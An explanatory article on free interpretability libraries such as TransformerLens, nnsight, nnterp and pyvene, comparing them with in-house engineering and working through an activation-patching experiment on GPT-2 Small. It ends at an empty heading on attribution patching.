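# Open-source interpretability tooling as a substitute for in-house engineering talent

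## The engineering work behind an interpretability experiment

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Neel Nanda compared the work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled binary. Training produces a large set of numbers that performs a task well, and the researcher wants to know which algorithm those numbers carry out.

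Testing an idea about how a model works takes software. Engineers build it at large laboratories, while researchers elsewhere can use free tooling: code libraries for inspecting a model's internals, downloadable models and smaller helper networks, and hosted services that run experiments on someone else's hardware. The tooling matters most to conceptual researchers, who are better at framing hypotheses or theory than at building software, when their team has no in-house engineer to build and run its experimental systems. How far the tooling can replace that engineer depends on the work the engineer would have done.

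### What an experiment consists of

Interpretability researchers usually study language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a second component, the MLP, processes each position separately. Both components add their output to the incoming vector x, so the layer produces x + a + m, where a comes from the attention heads and m from the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

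A model's parameters are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. An activation is a vector the model computes at one layer and one token position while processing a particular text. People who only chat with a model don't see its activations.

An interpretability experiment studies a model's activations. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that such research follows a common pattern, in which the researcher inserts code between the steps of the model's computation. That code may read or overwrite an activation, measure how sensitive the output is to a small change, edit the parameters, or train a second network on the data it collects. Researchers usually read and overwrite activations with a hook, a piece of code attached to a point in the model.

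The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the official introduction to Nanda's free library TransformerLens, includes a small example. Nanda ran GPT-2 Small, an old and modest language model, on one sentence from the paper that introduced GPT-2. He recorded a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token, of 3.999. He then attached a hook that set the values of one attention head in the first layer to zero, which removes the head's contribution, and ran the sentence again. The loss rose to 5.453, meaning that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 1.8% to about 0.4%. The head therefore matters for this sentence, but finding out what it does there, and whether it matters for other sentences, would take more experiments, and researchers run hundreds of these.

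None of this works through the commercial interfaces of closed models, which return outputs but not activations. Interpretability researchers outside the companies that own those models therefore rely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

### Six jobs

Getting from the idea that an attention head might matter to a result such as 5.453 takes engineering work. This work can be divided into six jobs, though a small experiment may need only some of them.

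The first task is exposing activations. A standard program for running a model computes activations and then discards them. PyTorch, the software in which most researchers write neural networks, offers hooks, but they expose only a component's inputs and outputs. A researcher who wants a value computed inside the component has to know how its code is laid out. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the traditional practice as writing new hooks for each experiment.

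Running the model is the second job, and its difficulty depends almost entirely on the model's size. GPT-2 Small runs in a free online notebook. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. That requires several machines, and the experiment's code has to work with whatever scheme splits the model among them. The same researchers surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% worked on models that score below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although much stronger open-weight models had come out. They suggest that engineering barriers partly explain the use of weaker models. This is an inference by people who were building a service to remove those barriers, but it is hard to think of a scientific reason for so many researchers to prefer weak models.

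Some experiments need a third job, training auxiliary models. The most common is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Training these networks can still take a lot of computing power. For Gemma Scope, its collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the computing power that had gone into training the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and called the work "a significant engineering challenge".

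The fourth job, which comes with training, is storing data. A token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activation at a single point in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B takes about 8 kilobytes, 4,096 times as much, according to *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained sparse autoencoders on that model. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that the activations at one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole collection about 17 pebibytes, or some 19 million gigabytes. For Gemma Scope, DeepMind wrote the activations to disk and built a system of shared servers to read them back, because a single autoencoder could consume more than a gibibyte a second. It estimated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days cost at least ten times less than computing them again. The Llama Scope team lacked the infrastructure for that, so it saved nothing in advance and had the language model refill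 a buffer of activations whenever training had used up half of it. Someone has to choose between these approaches, which takes knowledge of disk throughput that a theorist has no particular reason to have.

The fifth job, verifying results, is the easiest to forget, because a program can run to the end and still be wrong. In his demonstration, Nanda writes that he will remove head 7, but his code removes head 8. The program runs and prints a loss without any warning. This is harmless in a tutorial, but in a paper it would lead to a claim about the wrong part of the model. A fault that changes the result without stopping the program is called a silent error. Hooks can also cause silent errors because they stay in the model until something removes them, so a run that crashes halfway can leave one behind to distort the next run.

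The last task is maintaining the code, which never ends and seldom leads to a publication. New models use new architectures and the underlying libraries change, so a script that worked in spring may fail in autumn, or still run but produce results that mean something different.

### Garcon and TransformerLens

By 2021, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had dealt with the first job through an internal tool called Garcon. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains why the tool was needed. With a small model, a researcher uses PyTorch hooks in a notebook, a document that runs code piece by piece and shows the results in between. This method has no obvious equivalent once a model no longer fits on one computer.

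To use Garcon, a researcher started a server by giving it a name and the location of a saved model, and the software worked out the model's configuration and the number of GPUs. The researcher then connected to the server from a notebook and attached functions to named "probe points" inside the model. On each run, the server passed the activation at that point to the function, which could save it or return a replacement. The important design choice was to run these functions on the server, next to the model. To find the ten tokens, out of millions of texts, that most activate a given neuron, the server can keep a running list of ten and discard everything else. Sending every activation back to the researcher would take orders of magnitude longer.

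Garcon came to around 1,000 lines of code, which sounds like something a determined outsider could copy. The figure flatters the task, because those lines leaned heavily on Anthropic's existing systems for spreading a model over many machines. Somebody had already done the second job, and that made the first one cheap. Elhage and colleagues published the design and offered to compare notes with other laboratories, but described their implementation as very tied to Anthropic's own model code. (With a later method, which partly traces the steps a model took towards an output, the company released a working library for open-weight models, as it announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).)

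The team soon used Garcon for essentially all of its interpretability work, including work on models small enough to study without it. Loading even a mid-sized model is slow, and a server that keeps a popular model loaded shortens what Elhage and colleagues called the "time to first plot".

Nanda, the second author listed on Garcon, then left Anthropic to do independent research and lost access to all this. He wrote TransformerLens because he had become "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", as he explained in its demonstration notebook. He named HuggingFace and DeepSpeed as good free software for using and training models, but said very little existed for examining a model's internals. He credited Garcon as the inspiration for TransformerLens's core features and modelled its hook points on Garcon's probe points. He said he wanted to make the gap between having an idea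 for an experiment and seeing its result as small as possible, so that research would "feel like play".

Nanda's second premise was that many important open problems need only a small model and an online notebook, as he put it most plainly in an early version of TransformerLens' documentation, *Transformer Lens*. The library depended on this premise. A small model fits on one GPU and takes almost no work to run, so one person can package access to its activations for everybody else. Garcon's original purpose, by contrast, was to reach the largest models Anthropic trained. Nanda gave outsiders the interface without the infrastructure beneath it, which they didn't need for the problems he had in mind.

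His aim is also close to a quantity worth tracking, idea-to-test time, which is the time from stating a hypothesis to getting a result that bears on it. Idea-to-test time doesn't count a result from the wrong attention head, even though that result appears just as fast as one from the right head.

### What a staffed laboratory does

Anthropic's own team meanwhile moved to larger models. In October 2023 it published work with sparse autoencoders on a small transformer. In May 2024 it applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model several orders of magnitude larger, and found tens of millions of what it calls features, or more neutrally latents, the individual units of a sparse autoencoder. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) that it needed more engineers to continue. The team had 18 members and wanted to add at least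 five senior engineers and two managers.

One of its two worked examples is shuffling. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained on data in random order, or it may learn patterns that reflect only the sequence. Shuffling was trivial while the data fitted on one GPU. When the data outgrew it, the team took a shortcut by dividing the output among several jobs, each of which read the entire dataset to pick out its share. That took hours, and later days. By the October 2023 paper, there were 100 billion data points of a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

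The fix came from a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog. Each job shuffles its own slice of the data and splits it into, say, a hundred files. The first files from all the jobs make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the next hundredth, and so on. Each of these hundred groups still has to be shuffled, and if a group does not fit in memory, the engineers run another pass. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, two passes can shuffle 10 terabytes and three can shuffle a petabyte, so the 100 terabytes that had caused trouble need three.

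The other example is viewing the results. To interpret a latent, researchers need to see which texts activate it, and the team wanted examples for millions of latents from a dataset of 100 million tokens. Finding the strongest examples was the easier part. Many jobs each searched a slice of the dataset, and a second round merged their lists. But a reader also needs to see how the latent responds to the surrounding words, and those activations were scattered randomly across the stored data. The engineers added a pass just to gather the activations for each group of latents into one file.

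Someone who understands sparse autoencoders thoroughly could still lose weeks to these two problems, because neither has much to do with the science of neural networks. The account is a recruitment post, so Anthropic had good reason to make the engineering sound hard and interesting. But DeepMind's figures support it on the scale of the data, and they have since risen. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes for the successor collection, announced in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

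According to the same post, Anthropic considers research and engineering "inseparable", which makes it hard to divide the work into a neat list of jobs. Its staff switch between scaling the current system further, launching an experiment and returning to the research, and they put off building heavy infrastructure until an idea shows signs of working. If that is right, engineers also contribute judgement about what is worth building, which a downloaded library can't provide.

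Anthropic's later hiring suggests that the two kinds of work have since become more separate. In an earlier version of its advertisement for a research engineer, Anthropic wanted people with some experience of empirical AI research to implement and analyse experiments. In the newer one, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, research experience is optional, and the first duty is to build and maintain the infrastructure for running models, extracting activations and altering them. The company writes that engineering and infrastructure "have become a bottleneck". The salary is $315,000 to $560,000 a year, so a small team might hope to use free software instead. Another Anthropic posting, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, adds security, privacy and the scheduling of large fleets of chips, which someone studying GPT-2 in a notebook hardly has to deal with.

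### Three senses of "substitute"

Whether free software will do instead is an ambiguous question, because a tool can substitute for an engineer in three senses.

A tool fully substitutes for an engineer when it does the whole job and the researcher needs nobody else for it. Someone who downloads a finished sparse autoencoder from Gemma Scope 2, for example, never has to store the 110 petabytes of data behind it. This applies only to the models that DeepMind chose to cover, and for any other model the whole job still has to be done.

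A tool partially substitutes for an engineer when it does some of the job and leaves the rest to the researcher. For example, TransformerLens has a function that attaches a hook for a single run and then removes it, which prevents many accidents. However, it cannot detect that a researcher typed head 8 when they meant head 7. Partial substitution is riskier than it looks because researchers can see what the tool handles but may not see what it leaves to them.

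In the third sense, the tool makes an engineer more productive without removing the need for one. Economists would call it a complement rather than a substitute. Garcon is the clearest case. Anthropic's researchers used it for nearly all their work by the end of 2021, and two and a half years later the company was short of engineers. Better access to models let researchers consider larger experiments, which led to the shuffling problem. This may not happen to a lone researcher who stays with small models, but it shows that a tool that saves engineering time doesn't necessarily reduce the number of engineers a team needs.

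The sense in which tooling substitutes for an engineer can depend on the job and the user. For a theorist with one GPU and a question about GPT-2, TransformerLens fully replaces an engineer on the first job and does part of the fifth, while the fourth isn't needed. For a team training autoencoders on a model a thousand times larger, the same library only saves the engineers a little coding.

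## Choosing a library that exposes a model's internals

A theorist studying GPT-2 on one GPU first needs a way to see the model's activations. Several free libraries provide this, and the theorist has to choose one before writing any code. Switching later is awkward because the libraries use different names for the same parts of a model and can return different numbers for the same activation.

Of the two main libraries, TransformerLens originally reimplemented each model in its own code, while nnsight wraps the model's original code. nnsight comes from the Northeastern University team behind NDIF, a service for running experiments on hosted models.

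### One implementation for every model

Most researchers load open-weight models through Transformers, a library from Hugging Face. It contains a separate program for each architecture, or way of arranging a model's components. The programs do similar calculations but differ in how their parts are named and organised.

Nanda's solution was a single general transformer, `HookedTransformer`, that could replace all of them. When a researcher loaded a model, TransformerLens downloaded the parameters from Hugging Face, rearranged them to fit its own layout and applied a few algebraic simplifications. It then ran the text through its own code instead of Hugging Face's.

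Because Nanda controlled that code, he could place a named hook point wherever a researcher might want to look. `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream as it enters the first layer. `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` is the set of numbers that determine how much each token position draws on each earlier one in the first layer's attention heads. Calling `run_with_cache` returns the model's output and a dictionary of activations keyed by these names, while `run_with_hooks` attaches a researcher's function to one of them for a single run. The names are the same for every model, so code written for GPT-2 also works on Llama.

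This suits a conceptual researcher well, because the names follow the theory of transformers rather than the habits of whoever programmed a particular model. But it made more work for the people who added models. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, called this the biggest pain point of the library's first two versions. Every new architecture took significant work to reimplement, and any difference from Hugging Face's version could hide a bug. Support for new models lagged behind the field, and requests for them accumulated. A researcher who wanted to study an unsupported model therefore still needed the engineering help that the library was meant to replace.

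### Wrapping the original model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed nnsight so that researchers could describe an experiment without editing the code that runs the model. Researchers write ordinary PyTorch instructions inside a `model.trace(...)` block, where they can read or change the inputs and outputs of every component.

The main example uses Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The experiment changes three neurons in one layer's MLP, where a neuron is one of the MLP's intermediate values. Setting all three to 10 at the last token inverts the meaning of what the model writes next, so it produces "lie" rather than "truth".

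This intervention takes six lines with ordinary PyTorch hooks. Two define a function that sets the three values to 10, and the other four attach the function to the component, convert the prompt into tokens, run the model and remove the hook. With nnsight, it takes three lines, which open the tracing block with the prompt, set the values to 10 and save the model's output.

The comparison slightly overstates nnsight's advantage, because the complete programs, including the lines that load the model and print the answer, are 16 lines without nnsight and 12 with it. The most useful saving is probably the line that removes the hook, which is easy to forget. But the line that performs the intervention is almost the same in both versions. Both require the researcher to know that Llama's neurons are the input to a component named `down_proj`, and that numbers 394, 5490 and 8929 are the ones to change.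 Finding those three neurons is the main research task, and it takes far more code than changing them.

### The intervention graph

The nnsight line that sets the neurons to 10 is reached before the model runs, so the values it would change don't exist yet. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues therefore designed nnsight to record the experiment as an intervention graph, which the computer carries out later.

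The starting point is the model's own calculation, written as a graph C = (V, A, E). V contains values, such as activations. A contains operations, which in nnsight are the model's PyTorch components. E contains arrows from each value to the operations that use it, and from each operation to the value it produces. The graph has no cycles because a model computes each value from earlier ones.

Each edit that the researcher makes is another, smaller graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows connect it to the model:

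- Getters bring values out of the model. A getter runs from a value in V to an operation in A′.
- Setters put values back. A setter runs from a value in V′ to an operation in A.

In the three-neuron experiment, a getter takes the vector about to enter `down_proj`. The edit replaces three of its entries with 10, and a setter feeds the new vector into `down_proj`. The intervention graph is the union of all the researcher's edits, and connecting it to C gives the complete experiment.

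A careless edit could make a value depend on itself. For example, a researcher might take the output of layer 20 and insert it as the input of layer 5 in the same run. Layer 20 can't produce its output until layer 5 has finished, but layer 5 now can't run without that output. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that, for every getter from v to a′ and every setter from v′ to a, no path leads from a to v or from v′ to a′. In this example, a is the operation at layer 5 and v is the output of layer 20, so the layers between them form a forbidden path. The researcher can still do the experiment in two runs, by saving the activation from layer 20 in the first and inserting it at layer 5 in the second.

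nnsight runs nothing until the researcher's block of code ends. It then executes the finished graph on the researcher's machine, or sends it to NDIF if the researcher has added `remote=True`. With this approach, called deferred execution, a mistake may not show up until the model runs. To catch some mistakes earlier, nnsight can build the graph with placeholder arrays, which have a size and a data type but no contents, and check that the operations fit together.

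Deferred execution is also the reason for `.save()`, which puzzles people who are used to ordinary Python. Values inside the block are discarded after the model's run unless the researcher marks them with `.save()`. Keeping them all would waste memory, since the researcher may want only one predicted word. At 8 kilobytes per activation, storing Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream after each of its 32 layers for a 1,000-token text would take about 260 megabytes.

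Later versions of the library work differently. NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2 describes code that runs alongside the model in a separate thread, with no recorded graph. When the code reads a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model reaches that layer and then receives the actual values. Getters and setters are still a good way to picture an experiment, but the code must now access components in the order the model runs them. If it tries to read layer 5 and then layer 2, the model has already passed layer 2, and the program stops with an error. The graph had no such restriction on reading, so someone who learns nnsight from the original paper may write experiments that are logically sound but still fail.

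nnsight had reached version 0.8.4 by late 2026. The tracing block and `.save()` remain, but NDIF's *nnsight* page for this version loads a model with `TransformersModel`, where the page for 0.6.2 used `LanguageModel`. The library works with any PyTorch network, including one that the researcher has built, and has ready-made wrappers for image-generating diffusion models and for vLLM, a program that runs language models quickly. A feature named `.source` also gives access to steps inside a component, which ordinary hooks miss.

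Speed is a weak reason to prefer either design. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who developed nnsight, timed it against the then-current version of TransformerLens on three models. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B and nnsight about 6, probably because TransformerLens had to convert the parameters. Once the model was loaded, activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with that from another, took about a third of a second in both libraries for a batch of 32 texts. On the older GPT2-XL, nnsight was nearly three times as fast, but the difference was about an eighth of a second. Although they would have benefited from promoting nnsight as the faster library, they advised researchers to choose by usability, features and fit with their existing work.

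### A uniform interface or the exact model

In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) described the choice between the two designs as a trade-off. TransformerLens gave researchers a uniform interface, but its reimplementations could differ numerically from the original models. nnsight preserved the exact behaviour of the Hugging Face models, but also kept their names, which varied from model to model. The layers were at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so researchers testing one hypothesis on both models had to maintain two versions of the code.

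Each side of the trade-off carries a different risk. If TransformerLens reimplements a model slightly wrong, a researcher may find something that is true of the copy but not of the original. If names differ between models, the researcher may test only one and never learn whether the finding holds for others. Dumas had a reason to stress the problem, since he was introducing his own library when he described it, but Larson, who maintains TransformerLens, gave much the same account of its weakness the following year.

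nnterp gets most of both advantages with a simple trick. It runs on top of nnsight and leaves the model's calculation alone, but gives the components new names. For each architecture, nnterp stores a dictionary of old and new names. GPT-2's `transformer.h` becomes `layers`, its `attn` becomes `self_attn`, and its final normalisation step, `transformer.ln_f`, becomes `ln_final`. Llama needs less renaming, because its layers only have to move from `model.layers` to `layers`. The original names continue to work for anyone who needs them.

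Renaming doesn't remove every difference. In some architectures a layer returns its activations as a plain array, while in others it returns a Python tuple with the activations as the first item. Code that unpacks a tuple can do something different to an array, so nnterp has shortcuts, such as `model.layers_output[5]`, that always give the activations themselves. The format can also change between versions of the same software. In NDIF's instructions for nnsight 0.6.2, the output of a GPT-2 layer is a tuple, so a researcher selects item 0 before setting the activations to zero. In the instructions for 0.8.4, the output is an array whose first dimension counts the texts in the batch. The old code would then zero only the activations for the first text, without an error message.

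nnterp also runs four checks whenever it loads a model. It tests whether the outputs of the components have the expected shape, whether attention probabilities sum to 1, whether an intervention changes the model's output, and whether skipping layers has effects that respect the order of the model's calculation. An engineer joining a project might write such tests in the first week, and a theorist might not think of them. Dumas reported that they caught a change in Hugging Face's software that had silently broken other people's experiments. He also described them as sanity checks that offer no guarantee of correctness.

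nnterp is narrower than TransformerLens. It covers more than 50 model variants (Dumas gives 16 architecture families in his abstract and 21 later in the paper) and includes a few standard methods, such as the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-token predictions, as if the model had stopped there. But when Dumas published the paper, nnterp had no standard names for an MLP's intermediate values or for the queries, keys and values inside attention heads. A researcher repeating the three-neuron experiment therefore had to use Llama's original names for the MLP values. The project's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists access to queries, keys and values as work still to do. nnterp can provide attention probabilities for many models, but the researcher has to switch to a slower form of attention, and a new Hugging Face release that renames one variable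 could break the feature.

### TransformerLens 3.0

The maintainers of TransformerLens originally wrote their own implementation of each model architecture. With version 3.0, in April 2026, they replaced this design with TransformerBridge, a loading system that runs the Hugging Face model itself. For each architecture, they now write an adapter that matches the parts of the Hugging Face program to a short list of general components (embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and block) and attaches hook points to them.

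Besides renaming parts, an adapter can separate outputs that the original program combines. An attention head works with three vectors at each token position. A query at one position and a key at another determine how much information moves between them, and the value is the information that moves. Hugging Face's program for GPT-2 computes all the queries, keys and values of a layer in one step. In GPT-2 Small, this gives 2,304 numbers per token, with no markers between heads. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists separate hook points for the queries, keys and values, each already divided by head, so a researcher can request the keys of head 8 directly. With nnsight alone, the researcher would have to know that GPT-2 Small has 12 heads with 64 numbers each, and that queries come before keys, to find the right numbers.

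Larson reported that the new system supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families when it came out, so the number of architectures about doubled, and each took work. The number of models rose much faster because one adapter serves every model with the same architecture, and people publish many modified Llamas and Qwens. Bryce Meyer, who maintained the library before Larson, said that version 2 supported 200 models and that a beta of version 3 had "hypothetical support" for almost 5,000.

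Much of the longer list can fairly be called "hypothetical." The project has tests that compare an adapter's output with the Hugging Face model's, and it publishes a table of the models that have passed from end to end. A researcher should look up the exact model there before relying on the total. Support also varies by architecture. The TransformerLens README describes support for Mamba, a type of language model that doesn't use attention, as experimental. The Mamba adapters have 81 separate tests, but the main benchmark suite doesn't cover them because it is designed for transformers.

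### The change in default weights

Researchers with existing TransformerLens code may not notice that TransformerBridge leaves a model's parameters as Hugging Face supplies them. By default, the old system simplified the parameters in three ways when it loaded them. Each simplification preserves the model's predictions but changes some of its internal values.

One of them, `fold_ln`, concerns the normalisation step before each attention or MLP component. This step rescales the residual stream to a standard form n, multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The next component then multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a vector b. Since

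W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) n + (Wβ + b),

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry and diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal, the library can absorb the scale and shift into a new matrix and a new vector. The component's output stays the same. But a researcher who inspects the vector just before the component will find n, where the original model has γ ⊙ n + β.

Another, `center_writing_weights`, shifts what each component adds to the residual stream so that its entries average zero. In models like GPT-2, this doesn't affect the output, because the next normalisation step subtracts the average anyway, but it does change the residual stream that a researcher reads.

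The remaining one, `center_unembed`, subtracts the average from the model's scores for the next token. With a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, scores of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores, but the highest score changes from 5 to 2.

These simplifications make some analyses cleaner. In direct logit attribution, for example, a researcher splits a token's score into contributions from individual heads and MLPs, and it helps to remove constants that don't affect the prediction. But raw parameters make it easier to compare results with those from other software. A sparse autoencoder trained on Hugging Face activations, for instance, is designed for the residual stream as Hugging Face's code computes it. The new default keeps the raw parameters, which is probably right for a library that now supports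 thousands of models.

Moving a notebook to TransformerLens 3 can change its results without raising an error. The migration guide calls the change in default results the biggest change in behaviour. After a researcher replaces the old loading command with the new one, the rest of the notebook runs as before, with familiar names and arrays of the right shape. To get the old numbers, the researcher must also call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Without that call, a figure that compares new results with old ones may show a difference caused by the software.

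Old notebooks that load models with `HookedTransformer` behave as before for now, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it. The new system also launched without some old options, including `n_devices`, which spread a model over several GPUs. Larson expected to have a replacement within about three months. The package index Depscope has since listed TransformerLens 3.1.0, so researchers with more than one GPU should check the notes for their installed version to see whether it includes one.

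### When the model isn't supported

The libraries differ most in the work needed to add a model they don't cover. With the old TransformerLens, an experienced engineer had to reimplement the architecture. With TransformerBridge, someone has to write an adapter and pass the project's tests, which is less work but still requires a close reading of the Hugging Face code. Larson was developing a tool that would use Claude to draft adapters, and hoped eventually to automate the task.

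With nnterp, a researcher can often add a model by listing about half a dozen names, such as those of its layers and attention components, and running the tests on it. nnsight needs no preparation because it accepts whatever structure the model has, but the researcher then has to understand that structure, which can take an afternoon of printing component names and checking shapes. None of the libraries removes the work of understanding an unfamiliar model, but with TransformerLens and nnterp, once one person has done that work, everyone else can reuse it.

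### pyvene

pyvene, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2024, offers a different way to write an experiment. Dumas describes it as declarative. The researcher specifies which components to change and what kind of change to make, and pyvene attaches the hooks. In nnsight, by contrast, the researcher writes the steps of the change as code.

Pyvene defines interventions in a specification, which is convenient for experiments that apply the same intervention at many places because the researcher only has to change the specification. For a new or irregular intervention, writing the steps directly in nnsight is likely to be easier. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that the two libraries can be used together, with pyvene running on top of nnsight. In their timings, both did activation patching at about the same speed.

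### Matching the library to the experiment

TransformerLens became more similar to nnterp with version 3.0. Both now run the original Hugging Face model and give its parts uniform names. TransformerLens has names for much finer parts, while nnterp is a thin layer over nnsight, which researchers can use directly when that is more convenient.

For a conceptual researcher starting out, teaching material may matter more than any of this. The TransformerLens README recommends tutorials from ARENA, a training course in AI safety, which use the library throughout and include exercises with solutions. ARENA also has a tutorial on nnsight. A beginner who wants to study attention heads in a small model should probably start with TransformerLens and switch only when the question requires a model or measurement it handles badly.

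| Experiment | Library | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Studying individual attention heads in GPT-2 or another small transformer | TransformerLens 3 | It has separate names for each head's queries, keys and values, and the most detailed tutorials. |
| Reproducing a result from an older TransformerLens notebook | TransformerLens 3 with `HookedTransformer`, or with compatibility mode switched on | Both apply the old weight processing, so the numbers should be comparable. |
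| Testing one hypothesis about whole layers on several model families | nnterp | The same code works on every supported model, and nnterp checks each model as it loads. |
| Studying a very new architecture, an image model or a network the researcher has built | nnsight | It accepts any PyTorch network and needs no adapter. |
| Reading a value computed in the middle of a component | nnsight | `.source` reaches steps that ordinary hooks can't. |
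| Developing an experiment on a small model and then running it on one too large for the researcher's machine | nnsight | The researcher can send much the same code to NDIF, after adjusting the component names for the larger model. |
| Repeating one kind of intervention at many places in a model | pyvene | The researcher changes a specification and doesn't have to rewrite the code. |

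## Running a first experiment with activation patching

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A theorist who has installed TransformerLens might want to know which parts of the model produce that answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies this task under the name indirect object identification. The indirect object is the person who receives the drink.

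A researcher can set a component's output to zero and see whether the answer changes. But a component can matter for many reasons, such as handling English grammar or signaling that the next word should be a name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends a more selective method. The researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ in one detail, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. This holds constant everything the sentences have in common.

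In this sentence, only the second "John" shows who is giving the drink. A reasonable hypothesis is that the model encodes this information at the second "John" and later moves it to the last token, "to", where it predicts the next token. Activation patching can test this and show in which layers the move happens.

### Two sentences and a score

The original sentence is the clean prompt. For the corrupted prompt, the theorist changes the giver's name, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".

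Both prompts need the same number of tokens. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* lists 15 tokens for a nearly identical sentence, including a marker the library adds at the start. The theorist's prompts also have 15. Counting from 0, the second name is at position 10 and the final "to" is at position 14. If a replacement name took up two tokens, every later word would shift by one position, and the program could still run but compare the wrong words.

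The theorist also needs a score for the answer. The model's score for a possible next token is called a logit, and the usual measure is the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John), which is positive when the model prefers "Mary". A difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 in favour of the correct name over 100,000 such sentences. The TransformerLens demo averages 3.55 over only eight, but individual sentences range from 1.72 to 5.77, so a single sentence is weak evidence for a general claim.

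### 180 patched runs

The theorist runs the clean prompt with `run_with_cache`, then runs the corrupted prompt to get its logit difference. In each patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but a hook at one layer overwrites the residual stream at one position with the vector stored from the clean run. The remaining layers then process the modified residual stream.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the result so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer:

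recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −2.5 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in a patched run. The recovery is (2.0 + 2.5) / (3.5 + 2.5) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so patching this one vector restores three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Recovery falls below 0 if a patch pushes the model further towards the wrong name.

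GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and the prompt has 15 token positions, so testing every combination takes 180 patched runs. The theorist can work out most of the results in advance. This kind of transformer never passes information from later positions to earlier ones, so the activations at the ten positions before the second name are identical in both prompts, and the 120 runs that patch them must give a recovery of 0. At the input to the first layer, the prompts differ only at the second name, so patching that position must give a recovery of exactly 1, and patching any of the four positions after it must give 0.

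That leaves 55 runs that can reveal something new. The other 125 have known values, so they also test the code. If a hook from an earlier run is still attached, or the position is off by one, some of those values will probably come out wrong.

Nanda did this experiment with a very similar sentence in *Attribution Patching*. In the early layers, the patches that restored the answer were at the second name. Around layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, the effect moved to the final token without passing through the words in between. This supports the theorist's hypothesis.

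The patching plot doesn't show what the model computes. The model might detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and send that fact to the end, or it might send the name itself and do the comparison there. Nanda points out that the same plot would fit both accounts.

He also advises running more pairs of prompts, and running each pair again with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped. GPT-2 Small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John" over "Mary", which cancels out when the researcher averages over both versions.

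### The code an engineer would have written

Without TransformerLens, an engineer would have had to find where GPT-2's program computes the residual stream, write code to store 180 labelled vectors from the clean run, write the hook that replaces one of them, and remove the hook after every run. The library does nearly all of this. *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, a tutorial on the Alignment Forum, presents patching as a task that takes about 50 lines of code.

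The theorist still writes the two prompts, the scoring function, a short function that selects the vector to overwrite, and a loop over layers and positions. A tutorial or a coding agent can supply most of that too. But someone has to check that the tokens line up and that the 125 known results are right, and an experienced engineer would probably do so without being asked.

### From layers to attention heads

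The sweep narrows the search to a few layers, but each layer has 12 attention heads and an MLP. Wang and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, traced the task to individual heads. They used a finer method called path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another chosen component. They described a circuit (a part of the model that carries out a particular task) made up of 26 heads in seven classes.

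In their account, some heads at the second "John" detect that the name has already appeared. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject), carry this information to the final token. There they steer three later heads, the name movers, away from "John", so that these heads attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. This explains why the recovery moves to the final token around layers 7 and 8 in Nanda's plot. Two other heads make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues speculated that they keep the model from being overconfident.

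### Attribution patching

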